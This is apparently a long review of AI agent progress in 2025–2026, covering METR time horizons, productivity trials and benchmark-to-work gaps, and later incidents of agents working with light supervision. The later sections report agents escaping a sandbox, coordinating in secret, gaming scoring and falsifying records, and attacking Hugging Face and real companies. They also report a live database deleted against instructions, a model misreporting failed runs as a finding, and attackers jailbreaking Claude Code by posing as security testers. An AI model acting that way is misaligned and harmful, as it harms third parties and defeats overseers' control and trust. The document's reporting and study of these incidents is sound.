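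The 80% horizon is the weaker of the two published figures. METR acknowledges that it isn't an independent measurement, because a single number, β, sets the slope at both ends of the curve. If a model starts solving a few more very long tasks, the curve flattens and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the model is no worse at short tasks. Moss argues that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and the hard ones lower reliability more than the easy ones raise it. Barry's results suggest the opposite, that METR's 80% figures are too short. METR also fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, so the curve should already reflect much of the variation Moss describes. Moss thinks the error would shift forecasts of progress by no more than about a year.

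Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned another assumption in METR's method, that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data. The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a typical 30-minute task was hardly harder for AI models than a typical 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On tasks held back from the fitting, the new method predicted success better than the old one by all 12 measures they used.

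This changes the earlier trend more than the 2025 trend. The estimates that changed most were for GPT-4-era models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Every model in the table above was already past the flat stretch, and for the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian also scored each model's general ability without using human time as the unit, and after rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that nobody knows whether the straight part of the line continues beyond the longest tasks in the set.

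### Past the end of the scale

In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours in February, and METR soon considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but the results were impressive even without a fitted curve. METR's set included 19 software engineering tasks expected to take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and 4 reliably. Cotra raised her forecast for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

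Cotra also doubted whether the idea of a time horizon makes sense for much longer tasks. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on the one before, but a team can split up a month-long project and usually benefits from doing so. If most very long projects are really collections of shorter tasks, agents that can dependably do 80 hours of work might be able to handle projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, since dividing up a six-month project well enough could itself take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team instead of one person.

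METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America, they added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

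A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about 10 times a year. At that rate, the 5.3 hours of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 would become 53 hours a year later, so a working week of about 40 hours roughly fits the trend. The comparison is loose because the tasks have changed again. The result is well above Cotra's January forecast and well below her March one. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large part of developers' spending on computing power. The November figures show no sign of a slowdown yet.

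The old difficulties remain with the longer tasks. Timing several professionals on a week of work each is slow and expensive, so expert estimates are likely to remain important. The week-long horizon also applies to METR's tasks, and Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI systems manage far shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google.

METR also gave models tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. METR specialises in designing such tests, so its standard was presumably high, and the verdict does not show how close the best ones came to being useful. Newsroom America reports that in another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

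A time horizon cannot easily measure these weaknesses. The method has to score every attempt as a pass or a fail and relies on longer tasks being harder, but grading a philosophical argument may take a person only a few minutes. An agent can therefore have a horizon of a week on checkable programming tasks and still be worse than people at a short task that depends on judgement. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more open-ended tests, was not surprised that models fell short on them, and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

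## Do the benchmark gains carry over to real work?

The gains carry over only partly. By late 2026 AI agents probably saved many programmers and researchers time, but they succeeded at real work much less often than one would expect from METR's time horizons. Signs of this gap appeared in 2025, when AI tools slowed down experienced programmers in a METR trial.

### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether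 they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Across 246 tasks averaging about two hours each, AI made the work take 19% longer. The programmers had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning forecast even larger reductions, averaging 39% and 38% respectively. The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long, so they specifically misjudged the effect of AI.

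Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks the programmers knew well, where they had less to gain from help.

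Inexperience with the tools does not seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before, but the slowdown was similar among those who had, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Chance is harder to rule out, because the estimate is imprecise. Correcting for the AI tasks having turned out slightly harder reduced the raw difference in time from 34% to 19%, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The trial is therefore good evidence that these programmers did not get the large speed-up they expected, and weaker evidence that AI slowed them down by as much as 19%. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a lot.

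### Why other experiments found gains

Earlier studies had mostly found that AI helps programmers. In one laboratory experiment, people with AI finished 56% faster, but the task was to write a very basic web server, and models had probably seen plenty of similar code in training. Field studies of ordinary work found increases of 14% to 51% in output, which they measured in lines of code, saved changes or pull requests. (A pull request is a proposed change that a programmer submits for review.)

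These measures can rise without any more work getting done. A programmer who splits one change into three pull requests triples the count, and AI often writes longer code than necessary. METR instead fixed the list of tasks in advance and measured the time each one took. In its trial, programmers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the forecast length of the task, so METR too could have reported a gain if it had counted lines. METR also deliberately chose experts, while previous research tends to find that less experienced workers benefit most.

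More recent data from companies suggest that writing code faster shifts some of the work to reviewers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully pass through to software output or employment. With agents, the bottleneck was review, which took longer, drew more comments and led to revisions more often. The review article *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster. The Faros data can't establish that AI caused the extra bugs, but they are consistent with Chen and Stratton's findings on review.

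### The follow-up and its missing tasks

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe a second trial that METR started in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. These are the forecasts and results of both trials:

| | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
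|---|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast, early 2025 | −24% | |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | −20% | |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured, later trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured, later trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the results alone don't show a speed-up. METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, because the trial lost many of the programmers and tasks that would have shown it. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

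Leaving out a single task that AI speeds up greatly can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Nine take 2 hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%. If the programmer leaves out the tenth task, the measured effect is zero.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Programmers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to report how long a task had taken.

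METR called its data "very weak evidence" about the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) stated more firmly that recent models cause "material acceleration". That is probably right, since most of the known problems with the data make the gains from AI look smaller. But this reasoning holds only if AI would have greatly sped up the tasks that people kept out of the study, and in the first trial programmers misjudged how much AI sped up their work.

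A newer design avoids the problem by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI. It also used a single task with an easily measured result, the kind on which AI tends to do best.

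### What maintainers reject

In these trials, a person could correct the AI's mistakes before submitting the work. METR (2026) also examined what agents produce alone, by asking four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review patches for the benchmark's tasks. The patches came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

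The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had accepted years earlier, and they approved only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree a lot about borderline cases, so METR counted a 68% approval rate as a score of 100%. A model whose patches they approved 34% of the time would therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests.

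Some of the rejected patches did not solve the problem, or broke other code that the tests did not cover. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. As models improved, more of their failures were only matters of code quality. This shift was large between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, although Opus 4 got barely more patches accepted. GPT-5 was clearly worse on code quality than Anthropic's models.

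The agents were at an important disadvantage because they had only one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting the standard, and expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. On the other hand, the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, which they would normally require.

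METR also assumed that patches which failed the automatic tests deserved to fail. OpenAI's audit found many tests that reject good solutions, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption. But METR checked 27 tasks itself and found a wrongly rejected patch in only one. OpenAI had looked specifically at tasks that its model often failed, so it would have found more bad tests than a typical sample contains.

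The study is consistent with real improvement in 2025, because the maintainers' approval rate rose along with the test scores. It rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly, but most of that difference disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best at their release. A benchmark score was a poor estimate of how many patches a project would accept, but a rising score tended to mean more acceptable patches.

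### Delegated research at OpenAI

Companies that build AI agents also use them heavily, and OpenAI has begun to publish data on how often the agents succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers work that its researchers delegated to coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed 46% of tasks without human intervention when the tasks would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

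These rates are estimates. An earlier report in the series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), explains that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and that a task's length was an estimate of how long a person would take. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If most of those were hard to judge, the remaining tasks were probably easier than average for AI. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures.

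The rise may also partly reflect what researchers chose to delegate. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 10% to 39% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The September report found that the use of agents for monitoring increased notably during 2026, but also that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower success rates. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't use the figures to separate improvements in the agents from changes in delegation.

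OpenAI's researchers find the agents valuable. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The question was hypothetical, and METR's first trial showed that people can misjudge how much AI helps them. The researchers also complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop".

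### Office and professional work

Epoch AI has tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, then marked the results against a list of qualities Epoch expects from an employee. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these criteria on average.

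A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model could do 65% of the job. Epoch would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision, and the models may have met mainly the easier criteria. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about the models, and someone who read only the final report could easily have believed that finding. In November Hong tested newer models, and again none met Epoch's standard.

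Scores on other tests of professional work vary so widely that a single percentage for "office work" would mean very little. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model in early November scored 12% on the GDPx test, which covers fields such as law, finance and chip design. The test is designed to be hard for the best models, and it leaves out industries where its makers expect AI to be less valuable, such as government and property. Like OSWorld, it therefore doesn't represent an average of all office work. GPT-6.2 Astra led the GDPx ranking by the end of November, although *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes it as bad at software engineering.

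### Naam's critique of the METR trend

Naam argues that such real-world data contradict influential forecasts that agents will soon do work that takes people months or years. Many forecasters reach this conclusion by extending METR's time horizons into the future. For OpenAI's and Google's models, Naam estimated METR time horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and compared them with horizons based on each company's internal data on agent performance. At an 80% success rate, the estimated METR horizon was 33 times as long as the internal one for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

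The same method gives a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models as of 1 September. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. They are 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through those rates at the ranges' geometric midpoints (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), reaches 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The 16-minute figure is close to Naam's.

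One objection Naam addresses is that the index may be a poor way to estimate time horizons. If so, the exact ratios could change, but the gap is large even without the index. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, is 18 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's own data. The ratio at 80% success is less reliable because, as with METR's own 80% horizons, it depends heavily on the slope of the curve.

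Another objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix an experiment that cannot work, or to use data it cannot access, whereas benchmark designers try to include only tasks that somebody can solve. If 20% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not complete more than 80% of them. Excluding the impossible tasks would raise the 50% horizon from 2.2 to 4.1 hours and the 80% horizon from 16 to 44 minutes, but most of the gap would remain.

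Part of the gap may also arise because METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may describe someone who already knows the company's code. If a newcomer would take three times as long, the 18-fold gap at 50% would shrink to sixfold. This adjustment and a correction for impossible tasks could together explain much of the gap, but nobody has published the data needed to test this.

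Changes in which tasks researchers delegate to agents make the internal horizon's growth rate harder to interpret than its level. The horizon will grow more slowly than the agents' ability if researchers give them harder tasks as they improve, and faster if researchers learn to avoid tasks that agents are bad at. Naam's comparison covers only June to October, so it is weak evidence of a slower long-term trend.

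Critics also suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead of the two companies Naam examined. Epoch's test gives little support for this, at least among public models, because Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same score. Anthropic's internal models could be better, but the company has released less data than OpenAI. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) protected information that could help other developers. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

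Naam seems right that a week-long METR horizon does not mean agents can take over a week of someone's job. It is less clear that METR's trend mismeasures progress, since OpenAI's success rate doubled on two-to-four-hour tasks and almost tripled on longer ones in seven months.

### Where the gap comes from

One cause is missing context. A benchmark task usually comes with everything needed to solve it, but the programmers in METR's first trial reported that AI did not use important unwritten knowledge about their projects, such as why an odd-looking piece of code had to stay. Someone who has worked on a project for five years knows much more about it than the agent, which may be why AI helped least on the tasks that programmers knew best. Better records and longer memory could reduce this problem even if models' reasoning did not improve.

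Agents also miss unstated standards that people apply. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a feature correctly for projects in the trial, but left out documentation and important tests or broke style rules. METR's maintainers rejected working patches for similar reasons. This is probably the easiest part of the gap to close, because a project can write its rules into the agent's instructions and easily check many of them automatically.

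AI systems have more difficulty with work that can't be checked automatically. When Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic in its house style and supplied many examples, the model put too much information in the chart for it to be clear. Developers have no automatic test for clutter, so they can't reward a model for clear charts as easily as for correct code. But the lack of an automatic check doesn't explain every weakness. OpenAI's agents completed only a quarter of tasks involving code for running models, although such code can presumably be tested for speed and correct output.

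The remaining cause is the level of reliability that people need, which depends on how they use the agent. Suppose a researcher delegates a three-hour task with a 46% chance of success, and must do the whole task if the agent fails. On average, delegating saves 0.46 × 180 = 83 minutes, minus the time spent instructing the agent and checking its work. The researcher gains about an hour if that takes 20 minutes, but loses time if it takes two hours. An agent that fails more than half the time can therefore be very useful to an expert who quickly recognises bad results, which may explain why OpenAI's researchers value their agents so highly.

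Handing over a task completely requires much more. Epoch removed basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time. Even so, Epoch has only partly automated chart-making in its daily work.

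## What have AI agents done under light supervision, and what went wrong?

Few of the AI agents that companies began selling in 2025 were reliable enough to take over a job, but people still gave them a good deal of freedom. Agents have since written software for hours at a stretch and run a small shop for months. They have also deleted a customer's database, carried out much of a spying campaign and, during security tests in 2026, broken into the systems of real companies. In most of these cases, people set the task and could look at the results but did not approve each step.

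### The agents of 2025

OpenAI released Deep Research in February 2025. The agent answers a user's question by searching and reading web pages for up to about half an hour, then writing a report with citations. ChatGPT agent, released in July, could also operate websites, fill in forms and run code, so its mistakes could have effects outside the chat. OpenAI designed it to ask for permission before actions such as purchases.

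Anthropic previewed its coding agent Claude Code in February and fully released it in May. It works on the programmer's own computer, where it edits files and runs commands. It normally asks before making changes, but users can turn this off. OpenAI launched its coding agent Codex in May as an online service that works on a copy of the project in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and proposes changes for a person to review. Working on a copy makes it hard for an agent to damage the original, though it can still waste time. An agent with a programmer's files and passwords can do almost anything the programmer can.

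### What does a 30-hour run show?

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had worked independently for seven hours on restructuring an open-source project at the Japanese company Rakuten. In September it said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could keep working on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. The same month, OpenAI said that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, had worked for more than seven hours.

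These statements show that a model and its scaffold can work through a very long series of steps without stopping or losing track of the task, but not how difficult the task was. METR's first estimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon, which measures task difficulty rather than running time, was only two hours. Some of a 30-hour run may be spent waiting for tests to finish.

The announcements also gave no success rate. If an agent completes a long job one time in ten, a company that tries the job 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success to report. A customer would need to know how many attempts failed, how often people stepped in, and whether anyone could use the result.

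### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a longer experiment in much more detail. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop, made up of a fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout, in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its task was to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices and chat with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could also email Andon Labs, an AI safety company whose staff restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesalers.

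Claudius found suppliers of unusual goods and refused requests for harmful ones, but the shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. An employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% employee discount. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but went back to offering them within days.

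On 31 March the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected, it tried to email Anthropic's security staff. It then recorded an invented meeting in which they had explained its behaviour as an April Fool's joke, and returned to normal. Anthropic could not explain what set off the episode or how the agent recovered.

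Anthropic's follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), describes better results with newer models and tools. Claudius now had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and could always see what an item had cost. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, to put pressure on Claudius and approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Fixed procedures evidently helped more than supervision by a similar model.

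People still had to step in. Both agents were ready to sign a contract to trade onions at a price fixed months ahead, until an employee told them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security guard, though it had no authority to hire, and the $10 hourly wage was below California's minimum. Employees caught these errors easily because they talked to the agent every day, and little was at stake.

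### The deleted database at Replit

Claudius's losses were honest errors, in which an agent tries to do its job and does it badly. In misuse, a person directs an agent to cause harm. Developers call an agent's conduct misaligned when the agent pursues a goal they don't want or uses means they don't want, such as knowingly crossing a boundary.

The best-known accident of 2025 was probably an honest error, though a more serious one. In July the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose customers create software by describing what they want. The agent had access to the live database as well as the code. Lemkin said he had repeatedly told it to change nothing without his permission. It deleted the database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin noticed and made the case public. The agent told him he could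 not restore the data, but he then did.

The agent wrote afterwards that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain a mistake can produce a plausible story whether or not it is true. The deletion served no obvious purpose, so error is the most likely explanation, but nobody published an independent investigation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones, which would have limited the same mistake to test data.

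### An espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that the company attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers connected Claude Code to hacking tools that could reach targets over the internet, and had it try to break into about 30 companies and government bodies. They got around its training to refuse by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. A few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and closed the accounts.

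Hackers used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of their work, according to The Verge's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI model Claude once again*, but people still chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

Smith (2025) notes that Anthropic called this the first documented large-scale cyberattack orchestrated mainly by AI. The evidence for the size of AI's role comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which gave outsiders few technical details to check. Misuse has continued. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns.

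### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, without any person directing them. In July 2026 OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret text called a flag. The instructions said that any other method would fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

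The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other, but they could all install software from a shared server. They found previously unknown security flaws in that server, which gave them a way onto the internet. They also used the server to leave each other messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work and gave one another assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group.

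Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the scoring program would also check their method, so they looked for a way to fool it.

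About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took passwords and other credentials, and copied limited internal data and four private code repositories. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. None of this raised their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check the method.

The two investigations differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a main reason, while METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found interest in the scoring program in 97 of them and interest in solutions or records of other attempts in 89. Scoring was the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. Most agents evidently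 had both motives, and METR did not check the classifications in detail, so the exact split is uncertain.

It is hard to call the attack an honest mistake, because many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 that had spent at least four hours on the message board joined in. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified the record of some of their own actions, but METR found only small tests of this, meant to fool the scoring program rather than people. OpenAI called the agents' conduct misaligned.

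Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intrusion was detected by a monitoring system that uses AI to sort security warnings. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and a day later it traced the attack to its own agents.

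OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. One of its teams saw agents using an improvised message board in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test in which agents were doing the same thing, but OpenAI acknowledges that on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. After the attack became public, OpenAI paused some of its training and California sued the company.

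METR's investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at the week of the attack. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. It made errors that they sometimes took a while to catch, so the counts are approximate. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. Hugging Face's own log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders confirms that the attack happened.

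### Four break-ins by Claude

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. In September Anthropic added a fourth case and assessed the models' behaviour more thoroughly.

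The task was similar in all four incidents. Claude had to find a flag hidden on another machine in a fictional scenario, and the prompt said that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so these agents worked for about as long as the ones that developers had advertised in 2025.

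| Model | What it did | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it tried to abort its task and could not | Anthropic has not yet examined this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
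| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Argued that everything was simulated and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. The website that hosted Mythos 5's package removed it automatically after about an hour, but Anthropic did not learn where the package had come from until its review. The Opus 4.6 case dates from January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

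In July, Anthropic considered the three incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude had been told it was offline and appeared to believe it. In September, the company said it had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs. It now judged that the models had been reckless and had shown biased reasoning by explaining away evidence that stood in the way of the task.

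The revised judgement rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 mention possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier history. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, which suggests that the model could read the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish.

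Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. Its main fault was almost never asking whether it had permission. The research model had looked best in July because it stopped by itself, which Anthropic took as a tentative sign that newer models behave better. But when Anthropic restarted that model, it continued the attack in most of the new runs, so the original outcome may have been luck.

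Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever the models did serious harm, they also wrote that they believed at least part of the situation was fake.

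The Claude cases were narrower than the attack on Hugging Face. Each run involved a single agent that kept trying to solve its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or cooperate with other agents. The Claude models also reached the internet through an open connection, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break out.

### How common are such failures?

Nobody knows how often incidents like these happen. The companies involved disclosed the espionage campaign, the Hugging Face attack and the four Claude break-ins, but not the Replit accident. The public therefore depends on companies to look for such incidents and report them. Anthropic found the four Claude break-ins because a competitor's announcement led it to search, and its first search missed one.

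Even Anthropic's figures do not give a useful rate, because most of the runs probably gave the agent no opportunity to attack a real system. The most relevant rate is how often an agent attacks when it has that opportunity. The July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. In August Anthropic found a seventh in a set of transcripts the review had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million.

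Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, saw Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Reports increased sharply in 2026, but this could be because agents became more capable, people used them more, or companies started looking.

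The Hugging Face and Claude break-ins also happened under unusual conditions. The developers had told the models to hack something and had switched off safeguards that customers' agents have. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. But the behaviour also occurs outside hacking exercises. In simulated programming and data work, also designed to provoke the behaviour, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 tried to get out of its sandbox in 59% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never did.

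METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. Calculating an incident rate would also require companies to record how many agents behaved well in similar situations.

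## Why is long autonomous work harder for people to supervise?

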